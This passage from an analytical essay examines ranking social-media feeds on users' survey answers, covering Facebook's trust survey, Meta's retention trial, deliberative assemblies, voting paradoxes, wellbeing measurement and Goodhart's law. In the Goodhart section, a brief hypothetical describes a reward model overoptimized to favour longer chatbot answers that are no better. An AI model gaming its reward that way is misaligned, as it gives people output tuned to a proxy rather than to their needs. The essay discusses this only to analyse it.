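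Johnson and MacLeod helped organize the assembly, so they may see it favourably, but they also report how little power it had. Its members spent more than 40 hours agreeing on 43 recommendations. The government drew on those recommendations for a 2024 bill, which died in January 2025 when the prime minister resigned and Parliament was suspended. "We're just 42 people," said Bajwa, who doubted that governments would act unless voters demanded it too. Other Canadians hadn't heard the arguments that changed her mind, so they had little reason to defend the result.

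Choosing people by lot doesn't eliminate nonresponse bias either. For a 2025 forum on the future of the media in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, organizers invited 6,470 randomly selected people, and 157 (2.4%) applied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *making media fit for the future*. That is about the same as the answer rate for surveys in Google's recommender system. The organizers balanced the final group by age, gender, education and other traits, but everyone in it was willing to spend several days discussing the media.

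### Facebook's survey of trust in publishers

In January 2018 Facebook said it would ask users which news sources they trusted and use the pooled answers to rank publishers for everyone. Adam Mosseri, its head of News Feed, told Seetharaman (2018), in *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*, that the company had consulted experts but found "a massive amount of disagreement" about what makes a publication credible. Mark Zuckerberg thought letting the community decide would be most objective, according to FIPP's *Zuckerberg and the ‘trustworthiness’ of publishers*.

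The survey had only two questions, which Nieman Lab published. It asked people whether they recognized certain websites and how much they trusted each one, from "Entirely" to "Not at all".

Mosseri said that by "broadly trusted", Facebook meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits. Suppose there are equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers. If 90% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers trust one newspaper, and 50% of each group trust another, both newspapers average 50%, but only the second is broadly trusted. Hafid and colleagues describe a similar approach, called bridging, which favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. Users of X can add Community Notes to other people's posts, and X uses bridging to choose which notes to display.

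Researchers David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked roughly 1,000 Americans Facebook's questions about 60 sites, according to another Nieman Lab article. People tended to distrust sites they didn't know. When the researchers counted only people who recognized a site, the gap in trust between mainstream outlets and fake or hyperpartisan ones shrank dramatically.

The invented example below shows the problem. It assumes that nobody trusts a site they have never heard of.

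| Site | People who know it, out of 1,000 | Trust among people who know it | Trust among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 900 | 65% | 59% |
| Fake news site | 50 | 60% | 3% |
| Good local paper | 50 | 80% | 4% |

If Facebook counted everyone, the fake site would rank very low, but so would the local paper, whose readers trust it most. If it counted only people who knew each site, the local paper would come first and the fake site would nearly match the national newspaper. Mosseri said trust was a big signal for publishers Facebook had data on and no signal for the others, so some small papers may have avoided being ranked low because few people knew them.

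### A panel that scores news for public value

Trust in a publisher is a poor guide to a single story, since a reliable newspaper also prints gossip. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of individual programmes they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025). This leaves out the opinions of people who avoid a programme, because they never rate it.

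Meese and Herbertson propose asking a nationally representative panel instead. They call the panel's judgments "civic ground truth", and their plan for Australia has five steps:

1. Researchers collect every article that the website News.com.au publishes in a month.
2. Software scores each headline on features such as how many people look up the names in it on Wikipedia, how emotional it is, and how unusual its combination of words is.
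3. The software groups similar articles, and the researchers draw a sample from every group.
4. Each panel member reads a short description of the public interest, then rates some of these articles for both personal and public interest.
5. A model learns how the ratings relate to the features and estimates scores for other articles.

This would avoid NPO's problem, because panel members would rate articles they might never have chosen. Asking separately about personal and public interest also lets Ines say that a story on water prices is important but bores her.

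The model is probably the weak point. Its features mostly describe how famous the people in a headline are and how the headline is written, which may have little to do with how important the story is. A plain headline about a bridge inspection might get a low score even if the panel thought such stories were vital. Meese and Herbertson chose features that they could apply to any news source, but a language model that read the whole article could probably do better.

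They also hope to use different weights for people with different civic outlooks, so that the majority doesn't override minority views. This would give back some personal choice. But if people who care little about politics got a feed with little political news, the feed would do less to inform voters. The plan was untested when Meese and Herbertson published it, and they left it to later experiments to determine what to recommend.

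### Assemblies drawn by lot

Ovadya's proposal gives people time to learn and argue before they decide. A company such as Facebook would pay an independent organization to run an assembly on one question. The organization would invite all users in a country to volunteer, then randomly select about 100 of them so that the group resembled the population. Members would be paid to spend one to three weekends learning from experts and interested parties, and at least one more weekend discussing proposals and voting.

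The company would promise in advance to carry out any recommendation that won more than 70% of the vote, or at least to explain why it was rejecting one that won more than 50%. The Belfer Center paper works through the example of political adverts, but also lists what recommendation engines should reward as a possible question. Ovadya (2022) said in a talk of the same name that one of his motives was to let people decide whether ranking should help bridge divides.

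Chance can decide a close vote in an assembly of 100 people. If 65% of all users would support a proposal after deliberating, more than 70% of the assembly's members would vote for it about one time in eight, assuming members voted independently. A company could reduce this risk by running several assemblies on the same question.

Meta has come closest to trying this, although its forums only advise the company. In the 2022 pilot, Meta asked 257 people in five countries what to do about misleading posts on climate change that contain no claim fact-checkers can debunk, according to its *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation*. One of the four options was to reduce the spread of these posts, for example by ranking them lower.

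BIT, the consultancy that ran the pilot with Meta, reported that participants generally opposed ranking the posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion. They preferred that Meta inform users, for example with warnings or labels. The steps Meta then described to BIT all involved giving users information, such as a tool for attaching trusted climate sources to comments. Participants might have voted differently if they had known how well each option was likely to work, and BIT said the organizers should explain this better in future.

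A much larger forum in December 2022 considered bullying in virtual-reality spaces. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed 56 proposals in small groups and questioned experts, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*. Support for making spaces with repeated bullying less visible rose from 53% to 63%, and support for letting platforms access video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Only 43% wanted to remove spaces with repeated bullying.

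The researchers also surveyed a control group that didn't deliberate, which lets them account for changes that would have happened anyway. But the participants who deliberated received briefing materials, heard from experts and talked to one another, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion. If the briefing caused most of the change, a platform could get much of the benefit by adding a short explanation to an ordinary survey.

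Meta lists three later forums, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, all about generative AI or AI agents. It credits the virtual-reality forum with helping to create a tool that detects speech and mutes people automatically. None of the five forums covered what Facebook's or Instagram's feed should promote in general, and Meta hasn't attributed any change in feed ranking to them.

### Ballots and feeds built by communities

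*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much quicker way to decide together. In its "daily algorithm ballot", users would see one question each morning about what to prioritize that day. The platform would pool the answers by region, announce a result such as "+30% local news", and adjust everyone's ranking for 24 hours. Each person's follows and interests would still affect their ranking.

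The ballot would repeat the town's choice every day without requiring anyone to learn about the options. It would also count only the views of people who chose to vote. Cheng and colleagues expect low participation and suggest putting the ballot at the top of the feed. Ovadya notes that hardly anyone took part in past votes on platforms' rules.

They also propose letting a community design a feed around its shared values and publish it for others to subscribe to. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system for something similar. A community chooses curators, and a model uses other members' votes to predict whether each curator would upvote a post. The post appears in the main feed if the share of curators who upvoted it, or probably would, passes a threshold.

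In tests on data from Reddit, the model predicted curators' votes correctly 82% of the time, compared with 66% for following the majority. Changing the curators noticeably changed the feed. A community could make every member a curator, including those who rarely vote, or deliberately include minorities whom a simple majority would ignore.

On Bluesky, anyone can already build a feed for others to use. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), Zhou, Wang and Zhang analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 of their creators. Some wanted to build a community, while others just wanted to provide a useful feed. They are unpaid hobbyists who get little feedback and have less data on users' behaviour than Bluesky does, so most are guessing at what their subscribers want.

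Subscribers who dislike a community's choices can leave, which largely answers the objection about personal choice. But people who find council budgets dull won't subscribe to a feed about them, so voluntary feeds can't do much to provide goods that depend on nearly everyone taking part.

| Design | Do people deliberate first? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled survey of trust in publishers | No | Facebook introduced it in 2018 |
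| Viewers' ratings of public value | No | In use at NPO |
| Panel scores extended by a model | No | Proposed in 2025 |
| Assembly that binds a platform | Yes | Proposed in 2021 |
| Forum that advises a platform | Yes | Meta lists five, none on feed ranking in general |
| Daily ballot | No | Proposed in 2026 |
| Predicted votes of chosen curators | Not necessarily | Built and tested on Reddit data |
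| Feeds that users build for others | Not necessarily | In use on Bluesky |

### Turning "more local news" into weights

People might use an assembly or a ballot to ask for 30% more local news, but most of the proposals leave open how to turn that request into numbers for the ranking formula.

The platform could multiply the score of every local news story by 1.3. In the earlier example with a survey term, the roof post scored 0.407 and the referee post 0.344. If a local report on new bus routes scores 0.25, the multiplier raises it to 0.325, which still leaves it third. It would need a multiplier of about 1.38 to pass the referee post and about 1.63 to come first.

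The platform could instead aim to raise local news from 10% of the posts people see to 13%, and increase the multiplier until it got there. But an average doesn't necessarily show who sees the extra stories. If half the users get 20% local news and the other half get none, the platform could reach its target by raising the first half to 26% and leaving the second half with none. That might reduce engagement the least, since the extra stories would go to people who already read local news, but it wouldn't do much for a town that wanted better-informed voters.

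Someone also has to decide whether a story about the local football club is local news, and what to remove to make room for it. People who vote for more local news haven't said they would give up posts from friends.

An assembly could settle more of these questions if its members compared actual feeds. The platform could rank the same posts with several sets of weights, test each resulting feed on a sample of users, report what happened, and ask members to vote on them. This would take more work than voting on a broad principle, but it would leave the company less freedom to interpret the answer.

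### When majority votes go in a circle

Even a group that understands its options may have no clear majority view. Suppose three groups of users rank three priorities:

| Group | Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Local news | Friends' posts | Practical advice |
| B | 35% | Friends' posts | Practical advice | Local news |
| C | 25% | Practical advice | Local news | Friends' posts |

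Groups A and C prefer local news to friends' posts, so local news wins that vote by 65% to 35%. Friends' posts beat practical advice by 75% to 25%, but practical advice beats local news by 60% to 40%. Although each group's ranking is consistent, a majority would prefer something else whichever of the three the platform promotes.

The voting method therefore decides the winner. If the platform counts only first choices, local news wins with 40%. If it gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, friends' posts win with 110 points per 100 voters, compared with 105 for local news and 85 for practical advice. If it holds a vote between local news and friends' posts, then a second vote between the winner and practical advice, practical advice wins. A company that chose the method after seeing the rankings could make any of the three win and still truthfully say that users had decided.

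Majorities can also disagree about how a feed should mix priorities. Suppose each group gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, and scores a feed by averaging these points, weighted by each choice's share of the feed. An equal mixture scores 1 with every group. Groups A and C would prefer 90% local news and 10% practical advice, which scores 1.8 with A and 1.1 with C but only 0.1 with B. Groups B and C would then prefer a feed of only practical advice.

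Voting on one number at a time avoids the circle, if everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. Members could each write down the share of the feed they want for local news, and the platform could use the median, the middle answer. No other share would beat it in a majority vote. But separate votes may not fit together. Suppose three members want these shares for local news, friends' posts and practical advice:

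| Member | Local news | Friends' posts | Practical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Median** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** |

The medians add up to 120%, so someone still has to decide what to cut.

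## Whether ranking on survey answers improves retention or wellbeing

Ranking on survey answers may lead people to answer the same survey more favorably, come back more often, or have better lives. These benefits don't always go together. Ines could rate more posts as worth her time without opening the app more often, or she could open it more often and sleep worse.

Most published results are about survey answers rather than retention or wellbeing. Some platforms had found links between predicted survey answers and retention, but in February 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for them. The links depended partly on whether a platform measured retention by views or sessions, and over what period.

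### A question about coming back

The most detailed public evidence since then is Meta's comparison of three survey questions. Bakhshi and colleagues received 198,843 answers. Of these, 63,708 were about how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and the rest were about people's interests or whether a post was "worth your time".

To see how far the questions overlap, the paper compares each person's average answers to them for each type of content. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about "worth your time" and at 0.58 with answers about interests. These correlations must come from people who answered more than one of the surveys, but the paper doesn't give the number of people who did.

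The researchers then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. They counted someone as returning if that person watched more videos that day than the least active 5% of active users. The baseline model used data such as the past 28 days of engagement, activity on the same day and the topic of the video. Each of the other models also used the answer to one survey question. The positive cases for AUC were people who returned.

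| Model | Accuracy: everyone | AUC: everyone | Accuracy: people with little history | AUC: people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

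A gain of five points in accuracy is surprisingly large for an answer about one video. The answer probably reflects the person more than the video. Someone about to go camping for a week will say she is unlikely to return, whatever she has just watched, and someone who opens the app every morning out of habit will say she is likely to. Their answers help predict who will come back tomorrow, but they don't show that more videos of the same kind would bring anyone back.

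The finding that "worth your time" answers didn't predict whether users returned is also limited evidence. One answer about one video is noisy, and a feed full of worthwhile videos might take months to affect how often people visit.

### What the 14-day trial found

To test whether the predictions could bring people back, Meta used its survey-prediction model to boost videos that people would probably say they would return for, and to lower those they probably wouldn't. Bakhshi and colleagues compared this ranking with the existing one over 14 days.

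| Measure | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Like rate | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% | −1.62% to −1.43% |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

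The paper gives these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense, because sessions per user is not itself a percentage.

A rise of 0.03% is one extra session in about 3,300. If Ines opens the app five times a day, she would have one extra session in nearly two years. A company with a billion users like her would still get 1.5 million more sessions a day.

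The evidence for this rise is also weak. The bottom of its range is close to zero, and the paper lists only statistically significant changes, without giving the number of measures Meta checked or the number of users in the trial. If Meta checked several measures of retention, one could have looked statistically significant by chance. The falls in reports and negative feedback are more than ten times their margins of error. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence that people saw fewer videos they objected to than that they came back more often. In a 2025 version of the paper, Bakhshi and colleagues called the improvements in engagement and retention "substantial", but they dropped that word from the published abstract.

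Other companies' results are similarly small or vague. Li and colleagues reported that Kuaishou's satisfaction model raised a seven-day retention measure by about 0.04%. Meta announced that its interest survey had improved retention on Reels but didn't give a figure.

Two weeks may be too short to see the full effect. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, describe a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If sessions follow the same pattern along a smooth curve, then after t days:

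share of the eventual effect = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

About 28% of the eventual effect appears after 14 days, so a rise of 0.03% at that point would eventually become about 0.11%. But effects can also shrink as the novelty wears off. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%.

Participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Changes to content quality are one exception, and they may be the closest comparison for survey-based ranking. For example, when Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first but more after a year. If ranking on survey answers works the same way, short trials will tend to understate its benefits.

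Longer trials are possible, since at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more, but they are harder to justify inside a company. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is difficult to persuade someone to accept a loss on current metrics for a gain that may take two years to appear.

### Expecting to return and wanting to

Even a large rise in retention wouldn't show that people were getting what they want on reflection. Meta asks users to predict what they will do, and people can predict behaviour they regret. Someone who watches clips of road accidents until midnight and wishes she didn't could truthfully say that she is very likely to return for more, and Meta's rule would then boost those clips.

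The question still has some merit. Jonathan Stray argued in the same interview with Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. The correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" also suggests that many people say they will return because they valued what they saw. But about 60% of the variation in each answer is not explained by the other. Some of it is noise, some may be an expectation that similar videos will be useful, and some may be habit.

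Meta's method of validating the question makes this hard to settle. Bakhshi and colleagues favour it over the others because its answers predict whether users return, so that correlation can't be independent evidence that satisfying users is good for business. In the Kleinberg model, people can come back to a feed because it is valuable or because it is moderately moreish. Regret or "worth your time" ratings might have distinguished the two, but the published trial results don't include them.

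Meta could also ask a random half of respondents, "Would you be glad if you came back for more posts like this?" If people expected to return for some kinds of video but wouldn't be glad to, Meta would know that ranking on its original question rewards habitual viewing of those videos.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that users benefit in the longer run. They also point out that the question covers only a single recommendation, not the whole session. For example, a user could be likely to return for each of 60 one-minute videos and still wish she had phoned her sister instead.

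### Why bad experiences change more easily than wellbeing

Platforms ask about more than single posts. Meta's TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey") asked about bad experiences such as bullying, impersonation and links to pages with too many adverts.

Such a survey can find harm that software misses. "See you tonight" is frightening when a stalker sends it, but a model that processes only the text can't distinguish it from a sister's friendly message with the same words. Users may also define harassment differently from the company.

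Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often affect these narrow measures. If a platform puts a larger negative weight on predicted nudity, fewer people will say they have seen any. Ranking on survey answers can also change what people are exposed to. In Facebook's 2020 test of "worth your time" predictions, views of posts containing misinformation fell by 12%. For someone who saw two such posts a day, that would be about one fewer every four days. The workshop paper gives no figures for the test's effect on retention or wellbeing.

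Broader measures, such as satisfaction and wellbeing, seldom change much. Facebook found that most ranking changes had no statistically significant effect on whether people were satisfied with its products or thought the company cared about them. Effects on wellbeing and polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. For example, Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

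The same change can look large on one measure and tiny on another. Suppose people see something upsetting in their feeds on one day in five, and it lowers their mood that day by half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of one point. If a new ranking halves the number of those days, the share of people who report seeing something upsetting on a given day falls from 20% to 10%. But average mood rises by only 0.05 points, because most of what affects mood happens outside the feed.

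The number of people a platform needs in each group to detect a change in an average is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The earlier rule of thumb gives only about a 50% chance.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed in each group | Surveys to send to each group if 2% answer |
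|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 700 | 35,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 310,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 870,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

By the same standard, the platform could detect the fall in upsetting days with about 200 answers in each group. As with mood prompts, also surveying people before the change would reduce the number of people needed to detect an effect on wellbeing. If their answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the number would fall by about half.

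Sending more surveys wouldn't remove nonresponse bias, which could easily be as large as the ranking's effect on wellbeing. If the new ranking made people about 5% more likely to answer for each standard deviation their wellbeing was above average, the survey would show a rise of about 0.05 standard deviations even if nobody felt any better.

Small samples don't explain every null result. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a holdout group that had gone six months without it. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

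As with mood, the average effect can be small even if the effect on a few people is large. Diet videos may be harmless to most users but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, so a platform might learn more by surveying people at particular risk. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that these experiments don't measure how ranking affects what people post, so they don't show that platforms have no effect on wellbeing.

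### Field trials by outside researchers

No field trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked people's feeds by their own stated preferences for several weeks and measured their wellbeing. Two trials are similar enough to be useful, but in both, researchers rather than users decided which posts to favour.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the usual rankings or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 sources, and a fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

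The remaining alternative came closest to ranking on stated preferences. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model guessed the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". But the participants had no say, and the researchers didn't systematically check the model's guesses.

Across all five alternative rankings, Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, which they measured with five statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed slightly, and the broader polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news had one of the largest effects on polarization (−0.044) and the worst effect on experience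 (−0.068), so a platform that tracked only one of these outcomes could have misjudged that ranking.

The trial could have missed a small effect on wellbeing. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, suggests that people's experiences may have worsened because the team hadn't tested the rankings on users first, or because news about the other party is unpleasant to read. Asking people about the added posts could have revealed either problem early.

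In a smaller trial, hiding toxic posts seems to have harmed people's mental health. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) recruited 664 people and hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. They counted a post as toxic if a model predicted that more than a third of raters would call it toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect.

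Loneliness rose even more, by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm to mental health was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers rather than large accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hiding hostile posts also hid what people's friends and political allies were arguing about.

The true effect may well be smaller. The estimate's 95% range runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, and small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. The estimate is also larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether before an election, which was 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations in two earlier experiments that used somewhat different measures.

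A feed based on stated preferences might avoid this harm. If Ines's brother posts a rude rant about the council, a toxicity filter would hide it, but Ines might say she wants to see it because he is her brother. But she might instead ask for a feed without rants, not realizing that it would make her feel more cut off from him.

Popowski and colleagues expect that people would use social media more purposefully if they described a feed in advance, and leave it to future studies to test whether this would improve people's mental health or attention. Some of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for creating custom feeds on Bluesky and related apps. Researchers could use it to run such a study on phones as well as computers, without a platform's permission.

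## What happens when survey answers become the target

Most published trials of survey-based ranking last a few weeks, so creators have little time to learn which posts the ranking rewards. But a platform may optimize for the same survey answers for years. Facebook introduced its "worth your time" question in 2019, and Meta now ranks Reels partly on an interest survey.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly, to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a feed ranked on survey answers.

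### Picking posts that the model overrates

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever someone selects on an imperfect score. In the simplest model, a score is the true value plus random error. A post with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a positive error.

Survey-prediction models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. If we measure both the prediction and the answer in standard deviations from their averages, then:

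expected answer = 0.2 × prediction

| Prediction | Expected answer | Chance that the answer is below average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above average | 0.2 above | 42% |
| 2 above average | 0.4 above | 34% |
| 3 above average | 0.6 above | 27% |

About one post in 740 has a prediction at least 3 standard deviations above average, so such a post would be near the top of a few thousand candidates. But Ines's expected answer is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, and the actual answer would be below average more than a quarter of the time.

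This calculation assumes that answers rise in a straight line with predictions, and that the correlation is the same for the candidates as for the posts in the survey. The last column also assumes bell curves. The expected gain of 0.6 is in Ines's answers, not her reflective preference. If the two correlate at 0.5, and the model's predictions are related to her reflective preference only through her answers, the expected gain in that preference is 0.3.

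*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest form of the problem to correct, because Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate how far to move each score towards the average. A well-calibrated survey model already makes this adjustment, so its predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers. The platform would undo the correction if it stretched the predictions to match the spread of the answers.

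Shrinking every survey score toward the average by the same proportion doesn't change which post scores highest. But suppose the correlation between scores and answers is 0.4 for posts about cats and 0.1 for posts about politics. A cat post scoring 1 standard deviation above average then has an expected answer 0.4 standard deviations above average, while a political post scoring 3 above has an expected answer only 0.3 above. The platform should then give the cat post the higher survey score.

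Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is weak when errors follow a bell curve. But when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the items with the highest scores can be worse than those just below them.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 candidate videos are staged animal rescues that the model overrates so much that they rank above all the others. The staged videos make up 2% of the selection if the platform picks the top 1,000, and all of it if the platform picks only the top 20.

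### Leaving the range where people answered

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces posts or feeds unlike those people were asked about. Suppose a platform surveys people about repair videos between one and five minutes long, and they prefer the longer ones. A model that extends this pattern will score a 40-minute video above all of them, even though nobody has rated one that long.

Users' answers can also change when the feed does. Ines may find a video about a rescue worker worthwhile when she sees one a week. If the platform then fills a third of her feed with these videos, she will get tired of them. Her earlier answers were accurate, but they described a feed where such videos were rare.

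The platform can correct this by surveying people about the new feed and retraining the model. Until enough new answers arrive, the feed will keep showing too many rescue workers.

### Raising the answer without improving the post

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that predict which chatbot answers people will prefer, gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers may tend to be long, so the model learns to favour length, and choosing answers by its scores gives longer ones that are no better.

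On a video platform, people who make their videos carefully might be more likely to add captions. A model that predicts survey answers could then learn that captioned videos get good ratings. If the platform added automatic captions to every video, the predicted ratings would rise, but the captions wouldn't fix a muddled explanation.

A platform can also raise the real answers without changing any videos. In the earlier example of a sneering video about a referee, 38% of all viewers were satisfied, but 80% of those who kept watching were. The platform could more than double the video's satisfaction score by moving the survey question to the end of the video.

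### Creators and campaigners adapt

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, the principle that the more a social indicator affects decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They also mention the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

A creator can benefit without influencing any survey answers. In the earlier example, the survey model raised its estimate for posts with practical instructions. Suppose the creator of the sneering post about the referee adds a tip on cleaning football boots, and the model counts it as practical instructions. The predicted chance that Ines would call the post worth her time rises from 30% to 38%, and the post's ranking score rises from 0.344 to 0.383. That closes more than half the gap to the roof post, which scores 0.407.

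Users can also answer strategically. After Mosseri (2018) announced the trust survey in *News Feed FYI*, anyone who received it could rate a rival party's favourite newspaper "Not at all" even if they trusted it.

Facebook's requirement that trust be broad would limit the effect of a campaign to promote a partisan newspaper, since the other side wouldn't join in. But it would make sabotage easier. If half the readers on each side trust a newspaper and one side organizes to rate it down, the newspaper would no longer count as broadly trusted. There is no public evidence that anyone did this on a large scale.

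### "Meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows how a measure can stop reflecting what people said they valued. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (December 2017) reviewed research on wellbeing and described the company's aim as meaningful interactions with friends and family. The next month, Facebook announced a ranking designed to encourage those interactions. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) summarized the purpose as more connecting with people and less consuming media in isolation.

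Falling engagement gave the company another motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more original posts their authors would write. So even at this stage, the company was considering both what people valued and what would make them post.

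The resulting measure, known as MSI, gave 1 point for a like and 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30 points, and a few words were enough to qualify. Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people, for example by multiplying them by 0.3 for strangers.

Those adjustments reflected the survey finding that people cared more about whom they interacted with than how. The ranking did not reflect another finding, that many people put a low value on having their posts reshared. Even a reshare without text counted five times as much as a like.

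The bigger problem was that the formula didn't account for what people wrote. If a stranger called Ines an idiot in a long enough comment, Facebook would count it as 9 points of meaningful interaction (30 × 0.3). The number of comments is a poor measure of what people find meaningful. Litt, Zhao and colleagues surveyed more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan for *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?* and found that people called interactions meaningful when they had an emotional, informational or tangible impact.

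### What Facebook found afterwards

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures of engagement and retention. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence on time spent on Facebook is mixed. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported a fall of roughly 5% at the end of January, and Hagey and Horwitz also report a decline. But people spent more time looking at their News Feeds, according to a 2019 internal note that Metz describes.

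The benefits to users were much harder to find. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a holdout group, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Measures of whether the feed was relevant and showed users people who mattered to them barely changed, if at all. The survey of 100,000 people described earlier found no difference in wellbeing.

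Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the small rise in satisfaction, because people who compare this month's feed with last year's may be noticing changes that also affected the holdout group.

Publishers and political parties adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, and cited a divisive post about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments. An internal analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

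In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The party had a reason to blame Facebook, but parties in several countries made similar complaints, and the incentive they described follows from the formula. According to FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook replied that divisions in society had been growing for decades before it existed, and that engaging with friends and family is better for people's wellbeing than the alternative.

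By then, Facebook was also judging other changes by their effect on MSI. Data scientists proposed that it stop boosting posts likely to draw comments and reshares further down a chain of shares. Facebook made the change for political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. But when staff proposed extending it, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook wouldn't launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. An undated internal Facebook plan for testing the wider change lists MSI among its "core growth metrics".

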